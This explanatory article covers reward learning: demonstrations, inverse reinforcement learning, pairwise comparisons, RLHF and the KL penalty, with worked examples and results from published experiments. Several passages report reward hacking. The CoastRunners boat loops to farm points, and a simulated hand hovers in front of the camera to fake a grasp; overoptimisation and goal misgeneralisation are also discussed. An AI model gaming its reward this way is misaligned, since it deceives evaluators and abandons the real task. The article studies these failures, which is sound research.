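# Learning reward and value functions from examples and human preferences

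## The parts of a reward-learning system

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods in which an AI system infers what to aim for from things people do, instead of having a designer write it down. People might perform the task, choose between two attempts at it, or mark which results count as successes. From this, the system learns a function that gives a number to a situation, an action or a piece of text, with higher numbers for better ones. It is then trained further to score highly on that function. Early work applied the approach to robots and video games, and it became widely known through chatbots. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits the success of ChatGPT's release to RLHF, which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's choices between answers.

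Designers have a system learn a reward function, rather than writing one by hand, because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Any rule for scoring the robot has to work from its sensor readings, and it is not clear what formula over camera pixels and joint angles would identify a clean table. A designer can use a simpler formula that usually matches the goal, at some risk.

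OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead, the trained boat circled in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The fault was in the reward, not the learning algorithm. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out that a better algorithm can make this problem worse, since it may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

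The case for learning the reward rests on two assumptions, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) state in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that programs have learned to tell cats from dogs without anyone defining either, so other fuzzy concepts may be learnable too. The second is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They concede exceptions, such as a bare yes-or-no answer, which may be as hard to check as to give.

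### Reward, policy, return and value

Reinforcement learning supplies the vocabulary. An agent (a program or robot that acts) is in some state, takes an action, arrives in a new state, and so on. A reward function r gives a number to each state and action. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, and it may assign probabilities to them instead of fixing on one. Since actions have later consequences, training aims at more than the next reward. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of the rewards to come, with later ones counting for less:

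G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts about 73 percent (0.9³) as much as the same reward now.

Lambert illustrates the terms with a thermostat whose target is 70°F. The state is the room temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One sensible policy turns the heater on below 70 and off otherwise. Suppose the room gains 2 degrees per step with the heater on and loses 2 with it off. A room that starts at 65 goes through 65, 67, 69 and 71, and the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the return over those four steps is 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.539. If the room starts at 69, the reward is 1 at every step and the four-step return is 3.439.

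In reinforcement learning, a value function gives the return to expect from a state if the agent follows a given policy. For the thermostat, a room at 65 degrees has a reward of 0 but a value of 1.539, because the room will soon be warm. In discussions of human values, a value function instead scores outcomes by how good people would judge them to be. A room at 70 degrees earns the thermostat a high reward even if the gas bill is ruinous, but most people would judge that outcome to be bad. The phrase has this second meaning below, except where the text refers to expected future reward.

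### What people supply

To give a demonstration, a person does the task while the system records it, for example by guiding a robot arm through the motion or writing a good answer to a question. A single demonstration contains a lot of information, but the person has to be able to give one. Christiano and colleagues note that people cannot easily demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and a very nonhuman shape. Leike and colleagues add that behaviour learned from demonstrations does not usually go far beyond human performance.

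A pairwise comparison requires less of the person. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and then watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. For each pair, they marked the clip they preferred, marked the two as equally good, or said they could not compare them. An answer took three to five seconds, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For a language model, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

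A person can define the goal by giving labelled examples of success. They might sort photographs of tables into clean and not clean, or supply only pictures of clean tables. A model called a success classifier is trained on these examples to predict whether a new situation counts as the desired result, and its output can serve as the reward. The person does not demonstrate how to clean the table or rank two half-finished attempts.

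A person reveals different information by choosing between two given options than by giving a demonstration. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use the example of a small grid world in which a robot must reach a goal square and a rug lies in the way. If a person is offered one path across the rug and one around it, both ending at the goal, choosing the path around reveals something about the rug but nothing about the goal. If the person instead demonstrates the path around, they have chosen it over every other path, including those that never reach the goal, so they also reveal that the goal matters.

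### One case through four stages

Whatever the data, four stages lie between what a person wants and a trained system. Krakovna and colleagues describe a failure, which they credit to the work of Christiano and colleagues, that shows where errors enter. A simulated robot hand was supposed to learn to grasp an object from human feedback, but it failed to.

In the first stage, a person's wants produce behaviour. The error at this stage is faulty feedback, which is behaviour that does not track the want behind it. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list many sources of faulty feedback, including inattention, payment per item (which favours haste) and partial observability, where the evaluator cannot see something that matters. In the grasping task, the evaluators wanted the hand to grasp the object,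 but they judged it from a flat picture of a three-dimensional scene. They could not see depth, so a hand in front of the object looked much like a hand around it.

A behavioural model then interprets what the person did, using an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. Christiano and colleagues, whose evaluators compared pairs of clips, assumed that evaluators usually choose the clip with the higher total reward, and do so more reliably when the difference is larger (the Bradley–Terry model). They also assumed that evaluators answer at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers would be wrong, so even the most obvious pair would get a wrong answer one time in twenty. Jeon and colleagues give a more general method that also covers demonstrations. It specifies the options the person was choosing among, then treats the choice as approximately the best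 of them.

The behavioural model is misspecified if people don't choose in the way it assumes. For instance, it can assume the wrong set of options. Suppose a person walks round the rug because a table is standing on it. If the model counts the straight path as an option, the system will wrongly infer that the person dislikes the rug. In the grasping task, the method treated clicks as judgements of the grasp, but evaluators could judge only the picture. One could attribute that failure to the feedback or to the behavioural model, since a model that allowed for the camera angle would have supported only weaker conclusions from the same clicks.

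The next step is to fit the reward model, a neural network that takes in what the robot sensed and did and outputs a number. Training adjusts the network until the choices its numbers predict match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Christiano and colleagues trained several networks and averaged their outputs, holding back about 37 percent of the comparisons to check each one.

More than one function can fit the recorded choices. "Fingers closed around the object" and "fingers in front of the object, seen from the camera" could predict the same clicks, as could many stranger functions. Which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some of the functions that fit the data over others. Drawing a straight line through two points shows such a bias, because infinitely many curves pass through both. Without any inductive bias, a learner could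 not generalize beyond its data. The network's design and the training procedure both contribute to this bias. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) counts the implicit preference that an algorithm imposes among the central questions of deep learning theory.

The error to watch for in fitting is wrong generalisation, where the function agrees with people on the recorded cases but disagrees with them elsewhere. Leike and colleagues warn that agents without human inductive biases may solve tasks in surprising or undesirable ways, and that even a lot of labelled data may not prevent this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes further and assumes that, in general, no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true human reward.

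In the last stage, reinforcement learning optimises a policy against the fitted reward function. The robot tries different actions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. People see little of this behaviour, and in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues they gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. The simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object. The typical error at this stage is overoptimisation, which means raising the learned score so far that the real goal suffers, but an optimiser can also fail to find good behaviour.

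Christiano and colleagues ran the stages in parallel, so evaluators kept judging new behaviour and the reward model kept training on their answers. This lets people correct a loophole after the policy finds it. It would not have fixed the grasping task, because more clips from the same camera would have been just as ambiguous.

### Distribution shift and the KL penalty

Optimisation also changes the behaviour that the reward model has to score. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases in a model's training data and those it encounters in use, and machine-learning models are reliable mainly on cases like the ones they were trained on. Distribution shift affects a spam filter when senders change their habits. In reward learning, much of the shift comes from the training itself. As the policy changes, it produces behaviour that no evaluator ever compared, and the reward model must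 still score it. Leike and colleagues think the problem is more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because an intact reward model can sometimes be used to retrain a policy that the shift has broken.

Developers of language models commonly restrain the shift with a penalty based on KL divergence (for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution P has moved from another, Q:

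D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The sum runs over the possible outputs x. Suppose a model initially gives each of two answers with probability 0.5. If training doesn't change those probabilities, the divergence is 0. If they move to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 × ln 1.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2, or about 0.37. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.64.

In the simplest RLHF setting, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, the reward scores the whole answer, and there is no discounting. Lambert writes the objective as the expected learned reward minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from the model that training started with. For example, if a prompt has two possible answers with rewards of 1 and 0, moving from the starting model's 50–50 split to 90–10 in favour of the first raises the expected reward by 0.4 and adds a KL penalty of 0.37β. This change raises the objective at β = 0.5,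 where the penalty is 0.18, but lowers it at β = 2, where the penalty is 0.74.

Evaluators have usually compared answers from the starting model or one like it, so a policy that stays close to that model also stays close to the reward model's training data. The penalty limits how far the policy can move toward answers whose scores nobody has checked, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate.

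### Fit, correctness and pursuit

Researchers can fairly easily test whether a learned reward fits its data by holding back some comparisons from training and counting how often the reward model predicts the evaluators' choices. A bad reward can still pass this test, because the held-back comparisons have the same faults as the training comparisons. In the grasping task, for example, a reward for hovering in front of the object could have passed.

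Checking whether the function is right on new cases requires people to judge those cases. Preferably, the cases are behaviour that the optimised policy produces, and the judges have a better view of it than the original evaluators had.

The CoastRunners boat successfully pursued its reward, but the reward was flawed. In other cases, the trained policy fails to pursue its reward function. Leike and colleagues call this the reward-result gap, a difference between the reward model and the reward that an observer would infer from the policy's behaviour. Rewards may be too rare to learn from, training may stall, or the agent may explore too little to discover which behaviour is rewarded. A policy can also competently pursue another goal that matched the intended one only during training, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

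Leike and colleagues see an advantage in learning the reward separately, because a developer can then examine the reward model and the policy one at a time. The right repair depends on which one is at fault, since better comparisons may do little for a policy that never learned to pursue the reward, and a more capable optimiser can do more damage if the reward itself is wrong.

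## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

A system can learn from a demonstration in two ways. In behavioural cloning, it learns to copy the person's actions. The designer treats each moment of the demonstration as a labelled example and trains a policy to predict the person's action from the state. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the system first looks for a reward function that explains those actions, then trains a policy on that reward.

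Behavioural cloning is simpler than IRL because it needs only the recorded demonstrations, whereas most IRL methods must repeatedly work out what behaviour each candidate reward would lead to. The main reason to use IRL anyway is that a reward may still apply when the environment changes.

In the thermostat example, a person keeps the room within 2 degrees of 70 by turning the heater on below 70 and off otherwise, and a cloned policy copies that rule. Then someone insulates the room and fits a stronger heater, so that the room gains 4 degrees per step with the heater on and loses 1 with it off. With the copied rule, the temperature now cycles through 69, 73, 72, 71 and 70, so the room is too warm one step in five. A system that had inferred the reward (1 inside the band, 0 outside) could make a new plan. It would wait until the temperature fell to 68 before turning the heater on, and the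 temperature would cycle through 68, 72, 71, 70 and 69, which are all inside the band.

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that even a change in the environment's noise level can make a learned policy unusable, while the reward still transfers. Similarly, Abbeel and Ng observe in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that a car cannot replay an expert's route down a highway, because the traffic is different each time. They call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", though they present this as a presupposition of reinforcement learning, not a finding.

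The advantage depends on inferring the right reward. A reward of 1 for having the heater on below 70 and off otherwise would explain the person's behaviour perfectly, but it would carry over to the new heater no better than the cloned policy.

### Rewards that make the demonstration optimal

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, and describe all the reward functions for which that is true. Suppose the person takes action a* in state s. For every other available action a, the reward must satisfy

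Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sums run over all next states s′. The value function V gives the expected return from s′ if the person continues to act as demonstrated. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the fact that a state's value is its own reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The reward here depends only on the state, so the current reward is the same for every action and drops out of the comparison.

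Suppose a person at a junction can enter room A or room B and must then stay there. The person enters A. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward per step (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10), so the condition reduces to R(A) ≥ R(B). Rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B satisfy it, as do 1 and 0.99, or 0 and 0. The all-zero reward makes every policy optimal, so it satisfies the condition for any demonstration, and a system that chose it would have learned nothing about the person's preferences.

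To avoid such answers, Ng and Russell choose among the rewards that fit. Course slides from Brown University (2024) set out the rule: prefer the reward that makes the demonstrated action beat the alternatives by the most, subject to a cap on the size of the reward and a penalty that favours rewards with few non-zero entries. With a cap of 1 in either direction and a small penalty, the rule gives room A a reward of +1 and room B a reward of −1. It would give the same answer for a person who barely preferred A and for one who hated B. The direction of the preference comes from the demonstration, but its strength comes from the cap. The slides call the original algorithm impractical but an important first step. (A later section describes the full set of rewards that fit.)

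### Matching feature counts

Abbeel and Ng found a way to do about as well as the demonstrator without settling which reward is right. The designer first lists some features, numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a state, such as whether a car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is the list of features and w is the unknown list of weights. A policy π then has the expected return

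w · μ(π), where μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The list μ(π) contains the average discounted count of each feature under the policy. It does not involve the weights, so a learner can estimate the expert's counts from the demonstrations alone. If a learner's counts equal the expert's, the two returns are equal whatever the weights are. If the counts are merely close, the returns are close too:

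|w·μ(π) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds if the list of weights has length at most 1 and the two lists of counts are at most ε apart. Suppose the expert's counts are 8 for the right lane and 2 for the middle lane, and the learner's are 7.9 and 2.1, a distance of about 0.14. With weights of 0.5 and −0.5, the returns are 3.0 and 2.9. With the signs reversed, they are −3.0 and −2.9. No permitted weights can make the returns differ by more than that distance.

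To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one and looks for weights under which the expert beats it by the widest margin. It trains a new policy to maximize reward under those weights, then looks for weights under which the expert beats both policies. It repeats these steps, adding a policy each time, until no weights give the expert a margin above ε over all of them. A designer can then inspect the policies and pick one, or the system can mix them by choosing one at random at the start of each run.

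The guarantee covers only what the features describe. If the expert steers around potholes and no feature records potholes, a learner can match every feature count and still drive through them. Abbeel and Ng show that the resulting loss is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. They also say that the algorithm may never recover the expert's true weights. This makes transfer less promising, because matching the counts guarantees a good return only in the environment where the learner matched them, and the wrong weights could lead to bad driving on a different road.

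In their main experiment, one of the two researchers drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, on a highway where every other car was slower. The learner imitated each style recognisably, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. Two of the styles led to equally frequent collisions. In one, the driver stayed off the road on the right and swerved back to hit cars, while in the other, the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored everything in it. The learned weight on collisions was 0.108 for the first style, larger than any of the lane weights reported for it. For the second, it was 0.009, compared with 0.813 for being in the middle lane. The weights therefore distinguished a driver who was trying to hit cars from one who was indifferent to hitting them, which a record of collisions alone could not do. This result is only suggestive, because the theory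 guarantees nothing about the weights and the experiment had no true reward to check them against.

### Nine walks in ten

People are not perfectly consistent, and a strict assumption of optimality handles this badly. Suppose a person crossing a park takes the path nine times in ten and cuts across the lawn the other time. If every choice has to be optimal, the two routes must be equally good, even though the person takes the path far more often.

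Boltzmann rationality is a softer assumption. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

P(path) = exp(b·R(path)) / [exp(b·R(path)) + exp(b·R(lawn))]

The coefficient b stands for how rational the learner assumes the person to be. At b = 0 the person chooses at random, and as b grows the person almost always picks the better option. Dividing this probability by the matching one for the lawn gives the odds, exp(b × gap), where the gap is R(path) − R(lawn). The observed odds are 9 to 1, so

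gap = ln 9 / b ≈ 2.2 / b

The learner infers that the path is better by 2.2 if it assumes b = 1, but only by 1.1 if it assumes b = 2. A more reliable chooser would produce the same split with a weaker preference, so doubling the assumed rationality halves the inferred preference. As b grows without limit, the inferred gap shrinks to zero, which matches the earlier result under strict optimality.

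The choices determine only the product of b and the gap. That is enough to find the best policy when the inferred reward is used alone, because doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The size of the gap matters when the inferred reward is weighed against something else, such as a hand-written fuel penalty, another person's inferred reward, or the KL penalty of the previous section. A robot that loses 1.5 in fuel by taking the path around the lawn will still take the path if the gap is 2.2, but will cross the lawn if the gap is 1.1.

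Small samples add further uncertainty. If "nine in ten" comes from only ten recorded walks, a 95 percent confidence interval for the person's true rate of taking the path runs from about 55 to 99.7 percent. At b = 1, the gap could then be anywhere from about 0.2 to 6.

### Maximum entropy over whole paths

A real demonstration contains a long sequence of choices, and matching feature counts does not say how likely each sequence should be. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many policies and mixtures of policies produce the same counts, and that some of them favour particular routes for no reason found in the data. Their solution is to use the distribution over complete paths that matches the demonstrated counts and otherwise has the greatest possible entropy, which means that it spreads its probability as evenly as the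 counts allow. When actions have predictable results, that distribution is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) is the sum of the features along it, and θ is the list of reward weights. Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole paths, with b set to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

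The learner chooses θ to make the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. It improves θ step by step, following the gradient of the log-probability L:

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

Here f̃ is the average feature count in the demonstrations, and the sum is the expected count under the current θ. A feature's weight goes up if the demonstrator shows more of that feature than expected, and down if the demonstrator shows less.

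Suppose the only feature in the park is 1 for a walk across the lawn and 0 for a walk along the path, so f̃ = 0.1. At θ = 0, the predicted rate of lawn walks is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. A full step moves θ to −0.4, which lowers the predicted rate to 0.4, and the next step moves θ to about −0.7. The steps get smaller until θ reaches −2.2, where the predicted rate is also 0.1. The feature counts then match, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies, and the learner has a single policy instead of a mixture. When actions have random results, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

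Some earlier methods applied the exponential rule to each action instead of each whole path. Ziebart and colleagues show the difference with three equally good routes from A to B. At the first fork, one road leads directly to B, and the other later divides into two. The whole-path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model gives the two roads at the fork equal probability, so the direct route gets one half and the others a quarter each. This error can also affect the inferred reward. If drivers use all three routes equally often, twice as many take the dividing road as the direct one, and an action-level learner would infer that the direct route is worse by ln 2, or about 0.7.

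The researchers tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. Each road segment was a state, and 22 features described road type, speed, lanes and turns. Each model had to predict the routes of 7,403 trips held back from training, given the start and end of each trip.

| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90 percent matched |
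|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, nothing learned from drivers | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest-margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Exponential rule on each action | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy on whole paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The improvement over the action-level rule is statistically significant but small, and a rule that predicts the fastest route achieves most of the same accuracy. The experiment tests prediction on the same road network, so it offers no direct evidence that the reward would transfer to another city. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later, much larger application to Google Maps, which learned a route preference function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips. It reports an improvement of 16 to 24 percent in global route quality.

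### The same inference in econometrics

Economists studied this inference before machine learning researchers named it. In 1973 McFadden published a model of how people choose between options such as forms of transport, and in 1987 Rust extended it to sequences of choices with later consequences. Researchers in the resulting field, dynamic discrete choice, infer people's preferences from their choices over time.

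Its models explain inconsistency differently. The person always takes the best action, but sees things that the analyst doesn't. On the tenth walk, perhaps, the path was flooded. The analyst represents these hidden influences as a random addition to the value of each action. If the additions follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, then Rawat and Rust show that the analyst should predict

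P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/σ)

where Q(a) is the return to expect after action a, apart from the current hidden influence, and σ is the spread of those influences. This is Boltzmann rationality again, with 1/σ in place of b.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two traditions share one model. A person with hidden influences of average zero and unit spread behaves identically to a person who maximises return plus a bonus for the entropy of their choices, provided both have the same reward and discount factor. No one could therefore tell them apart from a record of states and actions. The shared model also avoids the problem at the fork. It values a junction at the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of its exits' values. Without discounting, this adds ln 2 to the value of the dividing road for its two good continuations, which restores the equal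 thirds.

Even so, a robot should act differently depending on which explanation is correct. If the person crossed the lawn because the path was flooded, a robot that can see the flood should cross the lawn too. If the person was careless, the robot should stay on the path.

Economists also make the argument for transfer. They call a model that only summarises behaviour "reduced-form" and one that infers preferences "structural", a distinction Rawat and Rust compare to the one between imitation learning and IRL. Their example is Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been very high and has varied little, so past data cannot directly show what a lower tax would do. Researchers used a structural model to infer buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulate their choices under other taxes. The model predicted that cutting the tax on cars and raising the one on fuel would leave most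 citizens better off. Like the thermostat's new plan, this prediction depends on the inferred preferences being accurate.

### How many demonstrations are enough

Abbeel and Ng give a number of demonstrations that is always sufficient:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features, ε the tolerated loss of return, and δ the accepted chance of failure. The number does not depend on how many states there are, but it grows with the square of the required precision. With 15 features, as in the driving experiment, a tolerated loss of one tenth of the largest possible return, and 95 percent confidence, it comes to about 19,000 demonstrations. The driving experiment used one per style. The formula covers the worst case, so it says little about how many a typical task needs.

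In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) measure error as the KL divergence between the expert's distribution over whole trajectories and the learner's. In earlier guarantees, the comparable error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so cutting it to a tenth took a hundred times as many. They prove that it shrinks in inverse proportion to the number itself, so ten times as many are enough. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner's policy maximises return plus an entropy bonus, and that no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. If no such reward reproduces the expert exactly, the guarantee covers only how much the learner's error exceeds that of the best such reward. The work is purely theoretical, and they call for experiments in the conclusion.

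However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that behavioural cloning learns at the same rate as IRL when a simple formula in a few features describes the expert's policy. They consider IRL preferable when the expert's reward is simple but the policy is hard to write down directly, and cloning preferable in the opposite case. Abbeel and Ng had earlier found that IRL needed far fewer demonstrations than copying did on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, but the copying methods were weak. One repeated the expert's action in squares that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random everywhere else. The others assigned one rule to each block of 256 squares, which was too crude ever to equal the expert. The grid also suited IRL well, since only a few of its 64 blocks carried any reward. A cloned neural network that generalised from one square to the next would have been a stronger baseline.

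### Imperfect demonstrators

Boltzmann rationality allows for random slips, which tend to average out over many demonstrations, but not for mistakes that most demonstrators share. A maximum-entropy learner tends to assign more reward to whatever is common in the demonstrations. If nine in ten people take the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut, the learner will tend to assign more reward to the long route.

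*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model of how people choose with an upper bound, supplied for each demonstrator, on the gap between that person's return and the best possible one. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their bound. A person who uses a shortcut that nobody else knows can therefore rule out any reward that penalises the shortcut too heavily, even if that person does everything else poorly. Many rewards usually remain, including a constant one, so the method picks the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a clearly worse policy, such as acting at random. Ng and Russell's rule also breaks ties by preferring a wide gap.

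They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. The score was how far the truly best policy fell short of the maximum under the learned reward, so 0 was ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while a maximum-entropy learner's score fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

In a second test, a small language model learned from up to five demonstrators how to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each demonstrator could use one of five tools correctly. With all five demonstrators, the new method preferred a fully correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. The maximum-entropy learner averaged 32 percent across the different numbers of demonstrators, which is worse than guessing.

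In both tests the demonstrators were artificial, and each was competent where the others failed, exactly as the method needs. The guarantees also require the bounds to be true. A bound that is too strict can exclude the real reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on held-out data. For human demonstrators, setting a bound means judging how far a person falls short of the best possible behaviour, which is hard without already knowing a good deal about the reward.

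## Inferring a reward from pairwise comparisons

A system that learns from pairwise comparisons does not need a skilled demonstrator, but it does need a rule that connects people's choices to scores. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) is the score of item A, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50 percent, a gap of 1 gives 73 percent, and a gap of 2 gives 88 percent. This is the Boltzmann rule from the path and lawn example, with b set to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

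To fit the scores, the training procedure reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores predict the recorded choices. For one comparison, it is

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen item scores 2 more than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 less. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all comparisons. If evaluators judge a pair 100 times and choose A 80 times, the average loss for that pair is lowest when A scores ln 4, or about 1.39, more than B, because the model then predicts an 80 percent chance of A being chosen.

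If evaluators judge a pair only once, one answer has won every comparison, so widening the gap between the two answers' scores always lowers the loss on that pair. The gaps stay moderate only because one network has to score many similar answers and developers limit how closely it fits each comparison.

### Why the scores have no natural zero

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it. For language models, evaluators compare two answers to the same prompt, so a different number can be added for each prompt. Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 2 and 1, and gives two poems scores of 7 and 5. Adding 100 to both poems' scores wouldn't change the model's prediction for any comparison, because nobody compared a poem with a tax answer. The comparisons also don't show whether either poem is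 good, because they record only which one the evaluator preferred, whether both were terrible or both were excellent.

Researchers therefore set the zero point by convention, for example by shifting all the scores so that human-written answers average 0. This adds the same constant to every score, so how high one prompt's scores are relative to another's still depends on the network's inductive bias.

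The missing constants do little harm when a policy is trained on single answers. The policy chooses the answer but not the prompt, so adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt gives it no reason to change its behaviour. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy under a KL penalty is the same whatever the constants are, though they warn that poorly chosen constants can make training less stable.

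### From backflips to chatbots

Christiano and colleagues first tested their method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were hard to judge.

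They then taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do backflips, a task with no reward function. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour, and the robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat. The result depended on the amount of feedback and perhaps on who gave it. In *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019), another group used the method with 350 annotations, aiming for as many backflips as possible in eight seconds, and their robot did only one.

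The method scored a clip by adding up rewards that each depended on a single moment. Such a reward cannot depend on how many rotations a robot has completed, because the robot can look the same halfway through its second rotation as it did halfway through its first. *Preference Transformer* (2023) replaced this reward with one that also depends on earlier moments. With 300 human comparisons, Hopper learned to do two backflips in each jump, while an agent with the moment-by-moment reward failed.

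Comparisons also had an advantage over numerical ratings. Christiano and colleagues found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially on the robotics tasks. Human inconsistency cannot fully explain the advantage, because on those tasks a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to the exact total reward of each clip. The researchers suspect that the exact totals were hard to fit because the rewards varied widely in size. On Atari, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better.

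*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the approach to summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers collected 64,832 comparisons between pairs of summaries. The reward model began as a copy of a language model trained on human-written summaries, with a new final layer that produced a single number. It scored each summary as a whole rather than part by part. The researchers then trained a policy to maximize these scores, with a KL penalty.

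People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61 percent of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, which had learned only from human-written summaries, 43 percent of the time. Part of the gain came from length, because the models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length reduced the preference for these models by about 5 percentage points. The comparison data took thousands of hours to collect, and the researchers could not afford a matching set of new, high-quality demonstrations, so the experiment does not show that an hour spent on comparisons improves a model more than an hour spent writing good summaries.

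*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from one task to almost anything a customer might ask, producing InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers yields 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them all together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this.

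Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but no training on human feedback. A third model had as many parameters as GPT-3 and had learned only from the contractors' example answers, so measuring InstructGPT against it isolates what the pairwise comparisons added. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to this model's about 73 percent of the time.

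Reward models predicted a contractor's choice about as well as another contractor's choice would have. Contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 percent of comparisons, and the reward models were 72.4 percent accurate on the contractors they had learned from and 69.6 percent accurate on other contractors.

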